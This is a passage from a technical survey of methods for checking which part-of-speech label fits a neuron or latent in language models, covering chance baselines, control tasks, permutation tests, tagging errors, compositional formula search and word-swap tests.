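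The usual baseline for a classifier is the accuracy of always answering with the most common class. It depends on the sizes of the classes as well as their number. Always answering NOUN is right 16.5% of the time in the training part of GUM. If NOUN and PROPN are merged, always answering with the merged class is right 22% of the time. In a one-vs-rest test for symbols (SYM), always answering "no" is right 99.8% of the time. Training on shuffled labels gives similar baselines. Saphra and Lopez's shuffled-label baselines were higher for universal tags than for Penn tags.

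The baseline for a group of units also depends on the group's size. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from small groups of BERT's neurons. Average accuracy was 0.81 with 30 neurons chosen at random and 0.95 with 30 chosen by the best selection method. With 100 neurons, the figures were 0.92 and 0.98. High accuracy from 100 neurons is therefore little evidence that a selection method picked the right ones.

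### Random labels for whole words

Shuffling labels token by token is a weak control, because "dog" may then be a noun in one sentence and a comma in the next. Hewitt and Liang's control task avoids this, because each word type keeps one arbitrary tag throughout. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the accuracy of a perfect memoriser, which answers with the most common tag for any word it has not seen:

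$$\text{accuracy}=1-u(1-m)$$

Here u is the share of test tokens whose word is missing from the training text, and m is the share of tokens with the most common tag. If u is 3%, a perfect memoriser scores 97.4% when m is 13% (roughly Penn's NN) and 97.5% when m is 17% (NOUN), so the number of labels hardly changes this ceiling.

In practice, probes fall short of the ceiling, and merging labels can widen or narrow the gap between their accuracy on real tags and on arbitrary control tags. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scores 97.2% on real Penn tags and 71.2% on arbitrary ones. Suppose a researcher merges both sets into coarser tags in the same way. Real accuracy can rise by at most 2.8 points. If one in ten of the errors on the arbitrary tags were a confusion between two tags that get merged, control accuracy would rise by 2.9 points, and the gap would shrink slightly even if merging fixed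 every error on the real tags.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, measured the gap for four sets of labels of very different sizes. Chunking labels mark which phrase a word belongs to, and supertags describe how it combines with its neighbours. The results for BERT, in points, are:

| Labels | Number of labels | Gap with all 9,984 neurons | Gap with selected neurons |
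|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 22 | 16.3 | 29.2 (1,000 neurons) |
| Penn tags | 44 | 14.5 | 31.7 (400 neurons) |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 5.8 | 27.2 (400 neurons) |
| Supertags | 1,272 | 7.3 | 15.1 (1,500 neurons) |

The gap tends to be smaller with more labels, but the four tasks also differ in subject, text and strength of regularisation. Chunking also had only about a quarter as many training sentences as the others. In two of the other three models, Penn tags had a larger gap than chunking despite having more labels. The number of neurons mattered at least as much as the number of labels. For Penn tags, cutting the neurons from 9,984 to 400 more than doubled the gap and barely changed accuracy. A fair test of granularity would be to train the same probe on the same text and neurons, once with universal tags and once with Penn tags.

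Control accuracy also depends on the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Hewitt and Liang found the opposite with an untrained network that read ELMo's trained word vectors. Its control accuracy was about 76%, compared with 71% for ELMo's first layer. The results may differ because of how easily a probe can identify words in each case. So a larger gap between tagging accuracy and control accuracy in one layer may only mean that words are harder to identify there.

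Researchers disagree about how to use the gap. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with a large gap. They observed that a more powerful probe with a small gap often gave the tag NNPS (plural proper noun) to singular names ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* recommends the most accurate probe, arguing that memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language. It also notes that a control task removes ambiguity by giving a word such as "love" a single label, although it can be a noun or a verb.

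Morphological features need a different control, because a word may have several at once. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) gives each word type a random set of features, drawn according to how common each feature is. It sets a minimum probability of 0.001 so that rare features also appear.

### The random-label control on Llama-3-8B

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli and colleagues ran a control of this kind on sparse autoencoder latents. When they gave each word type a random universal tag, their probe's accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.88 on the real tags. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for all tags, was 0.42 on the random tags.

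For the real tags, the paper reports a macro F1 of 0.97 in its text but 0.78 in its table. The lower figure is probably right, because the paper describes the difference between real and random labels as 34 to 37 points. A score of 0.78 gives a difference of 36 points, while 0.97 would give 55.

One of Bondielli and colleagues' results casts doubt on their conclusion that word identity plays a minor role. A probe trained on layer 0, where a token's representation does not yet depend on its context, matched the latents' accuracy of 0.88 and macro F1 of 0.78, so token identity is enough to reach those scores. Raw activations from layer 30 did only a little better, at 0.92 and 0.84.

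The two results are compatible because random labels rule out only word-by-word memorisation. In a trained model, the vectors for "dog" and "cat" are similar, and a probe can use that similarity to tag a noun that was not in its training data. Random tags remove this advantage, since they may label "dog" a verb and "cat" a numeral.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* estimates how much a word reveals about its universal tag. In English, uncertainty about the tag is 3.61 bits. Knowing the word alone reduces it to 0.64 bits, a drop of about 82%, and multilingual BERT's representation of the word in context reduces it to 0.23. A finer tag set may make context more important, depending on the distinctions it adds. The word nearly always shows whether a noun is singular or plural, but "called" can be a past tense (VBD) or a past participle (VBN).

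### Categories that are lists of words

If a tag covers only one word, as TO does, a test on it cannot distinguish a unit that detects the category from one that detects the word. The problem is milder for tags that cover a short list of words. A unit that detects two or three frequent modals can still score well on MD, and one that detects "and" can score well on CC.

To tell the two apart, a researcher can break the score down by word type. Suppose a text has 100 modals, and two units are active only on modals. Unit D is active on every "will", "can" and "would". Unit E is active on three quarters of the tokens of each modal.

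| Word | Tokens | Recall of unit D | Recall of unit E |
|---|---|---|---|
| will | 30 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| can | 25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| would | 20 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| could, should, may, might | 25 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| All tokens | 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average over the seven words | | 0.43 | 0.75 |

Units D and E both have an F1 of 0.86 on MD. Averaging over words instead of tokens separates them, and testing on held-out words separates them further. If the researcher selects units using "will", "can" and "would" and then scores them on the other four modals, unit D's recall is 0 and unit E's is still 0.75. The researcher should also choose the activation threshold using only the first group of words. Repeating the test with other splits is worthwhile, because the result from a single split of seven words could be due to chance.

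This works well for nouns and verbs, which have thousands of word types, but the tag TO covers only one word, so there is no second word to hold out. The researcher can instead keep the word fixed and vary its use, for example by comparing "to" before a verb with "to" before a noun phrase. The same comparison works for any word with two tags, such as "drink". A unit that responds only to the word "drink" will not distinguish the noun from the verb, so its AUC on the tokens of "drink" will be about 0.5.

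Some corpora separate the two uses of "to". In *Cross-Domain Evaluation of POS Taggers*, Hansen and van der Goot (2023) found that a later release of the Wall Street Journal text did not follow the original rule for "to". They retagged every instance as TO. A unit that is active only on the infinitive marker would match TO less well after this change.

### Rare tags

Splitting a category leaves fewer positive examples for each part, so scores become less certain. If a unit is active on 80% of the tagged tokens, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is:

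| Tokens with the tag | Interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 to 0.82 |

These intervals assume independent tokens. Ten tokens of the same word may carry little more information than one, so resampling whole documents or word types is a safer way to compute the interval.

Rarity also lowers precision directly. In Bondielli and colleagues' classifier with all 17 tags, precision was 0.92 for NOUN but 0.14 for the catch-all tag X, even though the classifier wrongly assigned X to only about 1.0% of non-X tokens and NOUN to 1.5% of non-NOUN tokens. Precision differs so much because the text has 29,289 nouns and only 331 tokens tagged X, so even a low error rate produces more false positives than true positives for X.

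Many researchers therefore drop tags below a minimum frequency, which also changes the results. INTJ, SYM and X together cover 1.4% of GUM's training text. Dropping them would raise the classifier's macro F1 from 0.81 to 0.89 without any change to the model.

A cut-off on tag frequency removes more tags from a fine tag set than from a coarse one. Hansen and van der Goot's test text has 2,084 tokens and 38 Penn-style tags. Requiring each tag to cover at least 1.5% of the tokens would exclude 19 of those tags but only 9% of the tokens. An average over the other 19 tags might look as good as an average over universal tags just because the difficult tags are gone. To compare the two levels fairly, a researcher can drop the same tokens from both and report how many tags the cut-off removed.

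### The best of many scores

Comparing 45 tags with each of the 4,096 dimensions of one layer of Llama-3-8B gives 184,320 scores, so the highest will look good even if no dimension encodes a tag. With 10,000 independent tokens, correlations between unrelated signals have a standard deviation of about 0.01, but the highest of 184,320 would be around 0.044. With 1,000 tokens, the highest would be around 0.14.

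Rare tags and rarely active latents can produce much higher values. Suppose a latent is active on 3 of 10,000 tokens and a tag covers 10 of those 10,000. If they overlap on a single token, their correlation is 0.18. The chance of this is 0.3% for one latent, but among 10,000 such latents about 30 would overlap with the tag by accident. By contrast, if all three of the latent's tokens were among 1,900 nouns, its correlation with NOUN would be just 0.04. A search for the highest correlation can therefore favour fine tags by chance.

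Published results often report the best match for each tag. For example, *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) plots the correlation between each Penn tag and its best-matching "chunk", a recurring pattern of activity, in every layer of LLaMA-3. The chance level for such a maximum needs to account for the whole search.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends testing explanations against randomised versions of the same analysis, including one with shuffled labels. (The title alludes to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish because it made thousands of comparisons without correction.) The test extends to the best of many tags and units as follows:

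1. Score every unit u against every tag t on the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels, keep the activations as they are, and repeat the full search. Do this B times, for example 999.
3. For each pair of unit and tag, subtract the average shuffled score and divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. Call the result z. This stops tags with high or variable chance scores from dominating.
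4. Take the highest z from the real labels, $T_0$, and from each shuffle, $T_b$. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T_b\ge T_0\}}{B+1}$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Any pair whose z exceeds the 95th percentile of the $T_b$ values is significant at the 5% level, even after accounting for the search over pairs. For rare tags, it also helps to set a minimum number of overlapping tokens in advance.

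Each shuffle should move a token's labels together, so that every NNS is still a NOUN. The search should also include every level the researcher considered, because testing Penn tags and universal tags separately and then reporting whichever did better adds another uncorrected comparison.

The test rules out different explanations depending on how the researcher shuffles the labels. If labels are shuffled among individual tokens, a unit that detects the word "to" looks highly significant for the TO tag. Swapping labels between whole word types of similar frequency is stricter. If "to" can swap with four other very common words, it keeps its own label in about one shuffle in five, so the p-value for this unit cannot be much below 0.2. The result is then not significant, which is appropriate because a single word is poor evidence for a category.

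Another option is to repeat the search on a network with random weights, which shows how much of a match comes from the input and the network's design without any training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this control, among others.

### Errors in the labels

Even hand-annotated labels contain mistakes. *CLiFF Notes*, a report on research at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that about 3% of the tags in the Penn project's text are wrong. *CrossWeigh* (2019) cites agreement of about 97% between annotators. Automatic taggers do about as well on familiar text. Manning reported 97.3% accuracy per token in 2011, but only 56% of sentences had no errors.

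Hansen and van der Goot break down tagging errors by tag. They trained two taggers, Stanford and Bilty, on the Wall Street Journal and tested them on a fan wiki about a series of video games. Accuracy fell from about 97% to 94% and 95%, and was 78% and 80% for words absent from the training text. The table lists every confusion that occurred more than three times with either tagger, and whether merging to universal tags or the 12-tag set would remove it.

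| Tagger's label | Correct label | Stanford | Bilty | Removed by UPOS | Removed by the 12-tag set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNP | NN | 9 | 10 | no | yes |
| NNP | NNPS | 7 | 4 | yes | yes |
| JJ | NN | 7 | 6 | no | no |
| NNP | JJ | 7 | 6 | no | no |
| NN | NNP | 5 | 4 | no | yes |
| NNP | NNS | 4 | 4 | no | yes |
| VBN | JJ | 4 | 5 | no | no |
| VBD | VBN | 3 or fewer | 4 | yes | yes |
| NN | NNS | 3 or fewer | 4 | yes | yes |
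| NN | JJ | 3 or fewer | 4 | no | no |

Taggers most often confuse common and proper nouns, which UPOS keeps separate. Using UPOS would remove 7 of the 43 errors counted here for Stanford and 12 of the 51 for Bilty, while using the 12-tag set would remove 25 and 30. A coarser tag set therefore reduces label errors only if it merges the tags that taggers confuse.

Bilty confused VBD and VBN where a participle modifies a noun, as in "a powerful weapon called the Staff of Chaos". Hansen and van der Goot also list "out" as notoriously difficult, because it can be an adverb (RB), a particle (RP) or a preposition (IN). Their text has only five particles, too few to estimate an error rate. People find some of these distinctions hard too. After two rounds of practice, the two annotators agreed on 152 of 164 tokens, or 93%. Both taggers use older designs, and newer ones may do better.

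Label errors lower the scores of units that detect fine distinctions. Suppose a unit detects past participles perfectly, but the tagger labels 5% of them VBD (past tense) and labels an equal number of past-tense verbs VBN (past participle). The unit's F1 for VBN is then 0.95. A unit that detects both past-tense verbs and past participles still gets 1.00 on a label that merges VBD and VBN, because confusing the two tags doesn't change the merged label.

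Label errors affect scores for rare tags most. The wiki text has 15 plural proper nouns, and the Stanford tagger labelled 7 of them NNP. Against that tagger's NNPS labels, a perfect detector of plural proper nouns would have a precision of at most 0.53 and an F1 of at most 0.70. The same seven errors would not affect a detector of all proper nouns tested against PROPN. The figures are uncertain with only 15 examples, but the loss for the fine tag is clearly large.

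Morphological features may be less reliable than coarse tags. *The UD-NewsCrawl Treebank* (2025) compares expert annotation of Tagalog with a model's output. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for universal tags and 0.70 for features. The project corrected 15% of the sentences where the two disagreed on tags and 22% of those where they disagreed on features.

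Label errors can also make a match look better than it is. Both taggers labelled "Nikulas", the name of a character, as plural. A unit that responds to a final "s" would also be active on that word, and the shared mistake would count as a correct match. To find out whether label errors raise or lower a score, a researcher can have samples of tokens checked by hand, both where the unit and the label agree and where they differ.

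UCREL, a corpus research centre at Lancaster University, provides a useful example of how to report label errors. It gives two sets of error figures for the British National Corpus, one that counts every wrong tag and one that ignores confusions within a part of speech. It also estimates how likely each other tag is to be correct when a given tag is wrong. With similar estimates for their own corpus, researchers could calculate the highest score a perfect detector could reach at each level of detail.

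## How to find the level of detail that fits a unit

Comparing two tag sets and keeping the better one can miss the right label. Suppose unit V is active on 50 of 1,000 tokens: 30 of the 35 past-tense verbs (VBD), 18 of the 25 past participles (VBN) and 2 adjectives ending in "-ed". It is inactive on the 50 verbs with other tags, which are 20 infinitives (VB) and 10 each of VBP, VBZ and VBG. The text has no auxiliaries, so all six tags fall under VERB.

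| Label | Tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBD | 35 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| VBN | 25 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Finite verbs (VBD, VBP, VBZ) | 55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Participles (VBN, VBG) | 35 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Tense=Past (VBD, VBN) | 60 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| VERB | 110 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

A researcher who tried only Penn tags and universal tags would pick VBD over VERB and report that the unit is a rather imprecise detector of the past tense. The feature Tense=Past, which covers both VBD and VBN, fits the unit much better than VBD or VERB.

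The following procedure would find it:

1. Score every category in the partial order, including those that cut across tag sets, because the best label may lie between two levels or outside both.
2. Choose the label on one half of the text and report its score on the other half, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.
3. Test the unit within the parent category and against the siblings, because a score over all tokens can hide a failure to separate them.
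4. Charge for complexity, because a longer label can always match the text used to choose it at least as well as a shorter one.
5. Change words in the text and check that the activation follows the label, because two labels that nearly coincide in ordinary text can come apart in edited text.

### Scoring and splitting the text

The first step needs only one pass through the model. The researcher gives each token its most detailed label, such as the combination of Penn tag, universal tag and features, and counts how often the unit fires on each label. Adding up these counts gives the score for every broader category. F1 works for units that fit some label well, but correlation is safer for units that fit only weakly. The researcher should report precision and recall with either score.

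For the second step, Oikarinen and colleagues advise finding an explanation on one set of data and evaluating it on another. Suppose that ten labels all have a true F1 of 0.60, and that each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten estimates will average 0.68, but the chosen label will average only 0.60 on fresh text. Overlapping labels have similar errors, which reduces this inflation, but a search usually covers far more than ten labels, which increases it.

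Each document should go entirely into one half, since a document repeats its own words and topics. The researcher should also set the activation threshold on the first half. As a check, the researcher can swap the halves and choose again. If the choice is VBD on one half and Tense=Past on the other, the text is too short to decide between them.

Weak units tend to get broad labels even when the text is split, and fixing this requires correcting the score for chance or using a different score.

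### Parents and siblings

Within-parent tests use only the tokens of the broader category. To check whether NNS suits a unit better than NOUN, for example, the researcher computes the AUC for plural against singular nouns and leaves out everything else. This shows whether the unit makes the distinction, but not whether it ignores singular nouns. A second test compares the sibling, NN, with tokens that are not nouns. The two results together point to a label:

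| Separates NNS from NN? | More active on NN than on other words? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | NNS |
| No | Yes | NOUN |
| Yes | Yes | NOUN, with a further effect of number |
| No | No | Neither |

The first row assumes that the unit is more active on plural nouns than on singular ones. A category with two parents needs a test within each parent. Plural nouns, for example, fall under both nouns and plural words, so a unit for them should separate them from singular nouns and from other plural words such as "they", as unit A does.

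Unit V has an AUC of 0.90 for past forms against other verbs, so it clearly distinguishes between kinds of VERB. Its AUC for VBD against VBN is only 0.57. It is active on 86% of past-tense verbs and 72% of participles, a difference that chance would produce about one time in five with so few tokens. On this evidence, Tense=Past is the better level of detail, although a longer text might reveal a real preference for VBD.

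### Grammar or spelling

Most English past forms end in "-ed", and the two adjectives on which unit V is active do too, so the unit may be detecting the ending. Irregular forms such as "went" and "taken" can settle this. Suppose that 48 of the 60 past forms are regular and 12 are irregular. The same total of 48 hits could arise in two ways:

| | Regular forms | Irregular forms |
|---|---|---|
| If the unit detects "-ed" | 48 of 48 | 0 of 12 |
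| If the unit detects past forms | 38 of 48 | 10 of 12 |

Twelve irregular forms are enough to tell these two results apart. The 95% confidence interval for the share of irregular forms that activate the unit is 0 to 0.26 in the first case and 0.52 to 0.98 in the second. The twelve forms should come from different verbs, because twelve tokens of "said" would test only one word.

Irregular verbs also help in choosing between VBD and Tense=Past. "Walked" is past tense in "she walked" and a participle in "she has walked", so a unit that is active on both may be responding to the word alone. "Took" and "taken" are spelled differently, so activity on both is better evidence for a category that covers past tense and participles. Verbs such as "put" allow a stricter test because their present and past forms are identical. A unit that is active on "put" in "yesterday they put it away" but not in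 "they always put it away" must be using the context.

A researcher can check for the opposite error with words such as "need" and "hundred", which end in "-ed" but aren't past forms. The researcher can add "ends in -ed" to the labels and score it like any other.

### A price for complexity

A description length measures how many bits it takes to tell someone, who already has the tagged text, which tokens the unit is active on. The message names a label and then encodes the unit's activity given that label. If N is the number of tokens, E(A) the entropy of the unit's on-or-off activity and I(A;H) its mutual information with the label, the total is

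$$L=L(\text{label})+N\,[E(A)-I(A;H)]$$

Mutual information alone is highest for the finest labels, but each extra part of a label lowers this total only if it saves more bits than it adds.

Suppose the list has 128 labels. Naming one then takes 7 bits, and choosing one of three operators to join two labels takes another 1.6 bits. The text contains 4 adjectives ending in "-ed", and unit V is active on 2 of them. The few bits needed to encode the activation rates are left out because they are the same for every label in the table.

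| Label | F1 | Bits for the label | Bits for the activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBD | 0.71 | 7 | 161 | 168 |
| VERB | 0.60 | 7 | 129 | 136 |
| VBD or VBN | 0.87 | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Tense=Past | 0.87 | 7 | 64 | 71 |
| Tense=Past, or an adjective ending in "-ed" | 0.88 | 24 | 49 | 73 |

Adding the adjectives raises F1 slightly but adds more bits than it removes, so Tense=Past gives the shortest description. "VBD or VBN" covers the same tokens, and its description is longer only because it names two labels. Description length therefore depends on the list of labels, which the researcher should fix before looking at the results. It can also rank simple labels differently from F1. Here it ranks VERB above VBD because only 2 of the unit's activations fall outside VERB, compared with 20 for VBD.

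The penalty becomes weaker as the text grows. With ten times as much text in the same proportions, Tense=Past needs 646 bits and the longer label only 509, because the longer label saves more bits on a longer text but takes no more bits to name. The weaker penalty is reasonable if the aim is to describe everything the unit does. If the aim is a label that people can read and compare, the researcher can also require a minimum gain in F1, such as 0.02, on the second half of the text.

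The two adjectives are worth checking before the researcher dismisses them. Taggers often confuse adjectives with past participles, so these may be participles that the tagger mislabeled, rather than mistakes by the unit.

### Searches that build the category

When no existing category fits, a program can build one. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps a short list of promising formulas and extends each of them. It works like this:

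1. Score every single label by IoU and keep the best ten.
2. Extend each of these with every label in the list, using AND, OR or AND NOT.
3. Score the new formulas, keep the best ten, and repeat up to a maximum length.

For their model of whether one sentence follows from another, they also added an operator that replaces a word with the five words closest to it in meaning. The Penn tags in that experiment described whole sentences, so it cannot show which tag fits a unit on single words. The same search can show this if each label applies to one token.

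For unit V and Penn tags alone, the search would start with VBD, at an IoU of 0.55, and reach 0.77 by adding VBN. Penn tags don't overlap, so ranking them by hit rate finds the best combination without a program. A program becomes useful when the list also includes features, words and spellings, which do overlap.

Beam search can discard a formula that would become useful later. The label "Tense=Past, or an adjective ending in -ed" has the highest IoU in the description-length table, at 0.78. To build it one label at a time, the search has to form "adjective ending in -ed" and then add Tense=Past. But the adjective part has an IoU of only 0.04 by itself, so it would probably drop off the short list before Tense=Past could be added.

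*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among formulas up to a set length that add one new label at a time. For each partial formula, it calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach and the minimum IoU the search is guaranteed to reach. It discards a formula only if its highest possible IoU is below the best guaranteed value found so far.

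On three image models, beam search missed the optimum for 9%, 23% and 39% of units, mostly in cases involving AND or AND NOT. The loss in IoU was small, though the wording of the explanation could change considerably. Among the affected units, the optimal explanations raised average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077 in the first model, from 0.046 to 0.049 in the second and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the third.

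A label can include an exclusion that the data doesn't support. Beam search described one unit as responding to ball pits or flowers, but not in dining rooms. The data contained no ball pits in dining rooms, so there was no evidence for that half of the exclusion. The optimal search excluded dining rooms only for flowers, and its label had the same IoU. A label such as "noun or preposition, but not plural" has the same defect, since English prepositions are never plural.

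The optimal search took 0.08 seconds per unit with 25 labels that never overlapped, and about an hour and a half with 1,198 labels that often did. Plain beam search took about as long in the second case. Penn tags alone resemble the first case. If every token also has a universal tag and several features, almost no token has just one label, which slows the search, according to the paper. All the paper's tests used image models, so the search's speed on grammatical labels is unknown.

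### The objection that longer formulas always fit better

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object to using IoU both to choose formulas in these searches and to show that longer formulas are better. Continuing a search to longer formulas can't lower the IoU if the search is allowed to keep the shorter one. In their tests on four image models, three-label formulas had a higher IoU than single labels for at least 99.8% of units.

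They propose checking with detection accuracy, the share of images containing the labelled thing in which the unit responds to it, even if it responds to only part of the area. By this score, the single label was better for 56% of the units in ResNet-18, one of the models, and the formula was better for 43%. Detection accuracy was also more closely related than IoU to how well the model classified images. Among images where the unit was active and its label was present, the correlation with the model's accuracy for single labels was 0.58 for detection accuracy and 0.04 for IoU.

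Makinwa and colleagues then ran a search that still ranked formulas by IoU but stopped when detection accuracy no longer improved. Of the 512 units, 245 kept a single label. For 179 of these, they judged that the label summed up what the longer formula had listed piece by piece.

For grammatical tags, this stopping rule has the opposite bias to IoU. On single tokens, detection accuracy is the same as recall, which favours the finest tags. Unit V's recall is 0.86 on VBD and 0.80 on VBD and VBN together, so a search over Penn tags would stop at VBD. The search would avoid this mistake only if the list already included Tense=Past as a single label.

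A formula's extra length sometimes describes real behaviour. Mu and Andreas found little improvement beyond ten labels in their image model, and the link between a unit's IoU and the model's accuracy grew stronger as formulas got longer. In the sentence model, IoU was still rising past 30 labels. We learn little about grammar from a formula that long, even if every part of it holds up on new text.

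La Rosa and colleagues suggest a further check, label masking, which removes everything from the input except the labelled part and tests whether the unit's activations stay similar. On text, this would be a harsh test for a unit that relies on context, such as one that distinguishes past-tense "put" from present-tense "put".

Scoring formulas on the second half of the text answers the objection more directly, since a part that matched only by chance no longer helps. Penalizing description length then removes parts that help too little to justify the length they add. The researcher should also run the whole search on shuffled labels, as in the permutation test for single tags, to see what IoU a formula of that length reaches by chance.

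### Graded activations

Some units distinguish words at two levels of detail, such as the one described earlier that activates at 3 on plural nouns, 1 on singular nouns and 0 elsewhere. Splitting the variance of a unit's activations between the two levels shows how much each contributes.

Let $a_i$ be the activation on token i, and let $\bar a$, $\bar a_c$ and $\bar a_f$ be the means over all tokens, over a coarse tag c and over a fine tag f. With n for the number of tokens under each tag,

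$$\underbrace{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}_{SS_{total}}=\underbrace{\sum_c n_c(\bar a_c-\bar a)^2}_{SS_{coarse}}+\underbrace{\sum_c\sum_{f\in c} n_f(\bar a_f-\bar a_c)^2}_{SS_{fine}}+\underbrace{\sum_f\sum_{i\in f}(a_i-\bar a_f)^2}_{SS_{within}}$$

The three parts measure differences between coarse tags, between fine tags under the same coarse tag, and between tokens with the same fine tag. Dividing each part by the total gives its share. The next table assumes that unit V's text has 70 adjectives.

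| Unit | Between coarse tags | Between fine tags | Within fine tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active at 3 on plural nouns, 1 on singular nouns | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Unit V | 39% | 37% | 24% |

Adding a middle level shows that almost all of unit V's 37% comes from the difference between past forms and other verbs, and only 0.6% from the difference between VBD and VBN.

Fine tags always explain some variance by chance, and more of it when there are more tags. With $K_c$ coarse tags, $K_f$ fine tags and N tokens, a corrected share is

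$$\frac{SS_{fine}-(K_f-K_c)\,\dfrac{SS_{within}}{N-K_f}}{SS_{total}}$$

If 36 fine tags fall under 11 coarse ones, fine tags unrelated to the unit still account for about 2.5% of the variance in a sample of 1,000 tokens, and 0.025% in a sample of 100,000. The same correction applies to the coarse share, with $K_c-1$ in place of $K_f-K_c$.

The formula assumes that activations vary equally under every tag, which is rarely true. Unit V is nearly always inactive outside past forms, so its average variation is tiny, and the formula's correction for separating VBD from VBN is only 0.02%. Shuffling the two tags among the past forms gives a better estimate of chance, about 0.3%. The observed 0.6% is less than twice that, which agrees with the within-parent test. Shuffling the tags of whole words is an even stricter test if a few words make up most of the tokens.

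Common tags also dominate these shares. Even if a unit separates comparatives from other adjectives perfectly, comparatives are so rare that this adds little to the total. The researcher can detect the separation by repeating the calculation on adjectives alone. A few very large activations can also dominate the shares, so it is worth checking whether the result holds when ranks replace the activations.

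The split works only if each fine tag has one parent. For labels that cross, such as Number and part of speech, the researcher can fit a regression with each label alone and one with both. The share that belongs to Number alone is

$$R^2(\text{part of speech}+\text{Number})-R^2(\text{part of speech})$$

and the share that belongs to part of speech alone follows in the same way. The part that either label could explain is shared. A last model, which gives every combination its own mean, shows how much depends on the combination. In the invented text with 190 nouns and 100 plural words, of which 60 are both, the shares are as follows, with "noun" and "plural" as yes-or-no labels:

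| The unit is active on | Noun alone | Plural alone | Shared | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 88% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| All plural words | 0% | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Plural nouns | 8% | 38% | 20% | 35% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) If the combination has a large share, the unit's label should include both conditions.

To handle graded activations, La Rosa and colleagues instead sort a unit's non-zero activations into ranges and search for a separate label for each range. For the unit with activations of 3 and 1, their method would label the high range "plural noun" and the low range "singular noun". These labels describe the unit well, but someone still has to notice that both are kinds of noun.

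### Swapping words

Sellam and colleagues built a check for false positives into DeepBase. It keeps the beginning of a sentence and swaps the next word in two ways. A baseline swap leaves the hypothesis signal unchanged, and a treatment swap changes it.

Sellam and colleagues give the example of testing whether a group of units detects coordinating conjunctions, using the sentence "He watched Rick and Morty." Replacing "and" with "or" is a baseline swap, and replacing it with "chicken" is a treatment swap. If the units detect conjunctions, "chicken" should change their activation more than "or" does. The null hypothesis is that the activation changes from both kinds of swap come from the same distribution.

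They measure the difference with the silhouette score. For each change in activation, let x be its average distance from the other changes of the same kind and y its average distance from changes of the other kind. The score is the average of

$$\frac{y-x}{\max(x,y)}$$

The score is close to 1 if the two kinds of swap have clearly different effects and about 0 or lower if they do not. It does not show whether a swap raises or lowers the activation, so a unit that becomes far more active on "chicken" would also score well. The researcher should therefore check that the treatment swap lowers the activation.

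Substituting "chicken" for "and" is a poor test of a unit's level of detail, because the two words differ in many ways. A unit that detects all short function words would respond to "and" but not to "chicken", and so would a unit that detects any word except a noun. Substituting "with" is a better test, because "with" is also a common function word and the sentence remains grammatical.

The treatment swap should therefore move the word to a sibling category, and the baseline swap should change as much as possible within the category:

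| Label | Original | Baseline swap | Treatment swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCONJ | He watched Rick *and* | or | with |
| NNS | We saw the *books* | children | book |
| NOUN | We saw the *books* | river | blue |
| Tense=Past | She *took* | walked | takes |
| Number=Plur | We saw *books* | them | it |

"Children" is plural but doesn't end in "-s", so a unit that detects the ending fails the test. "River" tests NOUN because it changes the number but keeps the part of speech. If a unit's activation drops for both "river" and "blue", NOUN is too broad, and the row for NNS is the next one to try. The words should also be about equally common and split into the same number of tokens.

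Some tests are impossible if the beginning of the sentence stays fixed. The past tense and past participle of "walk" are both "walked", so swapping one for the other can't separate VBD from VBN. The researcher has to keep the word and change what precedes it, as in "she walked" and "she has walked". In models that read in both directions, the words that follow must also stay the same or change in a controlled way.

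Word swaps show what a unit responds to, but not whether the model uses it. Sellam and colleagues mention an alternative, ablation, which removes the units and measures the effect on the model's output. The comparison should again involve siblings. If removing unit V harms the output equally after past and present forms, V's role may be broader than Tense=Past, even if V is active only on past forms.

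### Fixing a tag set in advance or searching

If every unit in two models is scored against a tag set fixed in advance, a researcher can compare how many units in each model match NOUN. Formulas found by search are harder to compare because the longer they are allowed to be, the more likely each is to describe only one neuron. When Mu and Andreas allowed one label per neuron in their sentence model, 39% of the labels they found each belonged to only one neuron. The figure rose to 86% with up to three labels per formula and to 100% with up to ten, so that no two neurons shared a description.

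A fixed list of tags also means fewer tests than combining labels into formulas. With 45 Penn tags, each unit has 45 chances to match a tag by luck. With 128 labels, three operators and formulas of up to three labels, the counting rule in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* gives about 18 million formulas, although many are equivalent.

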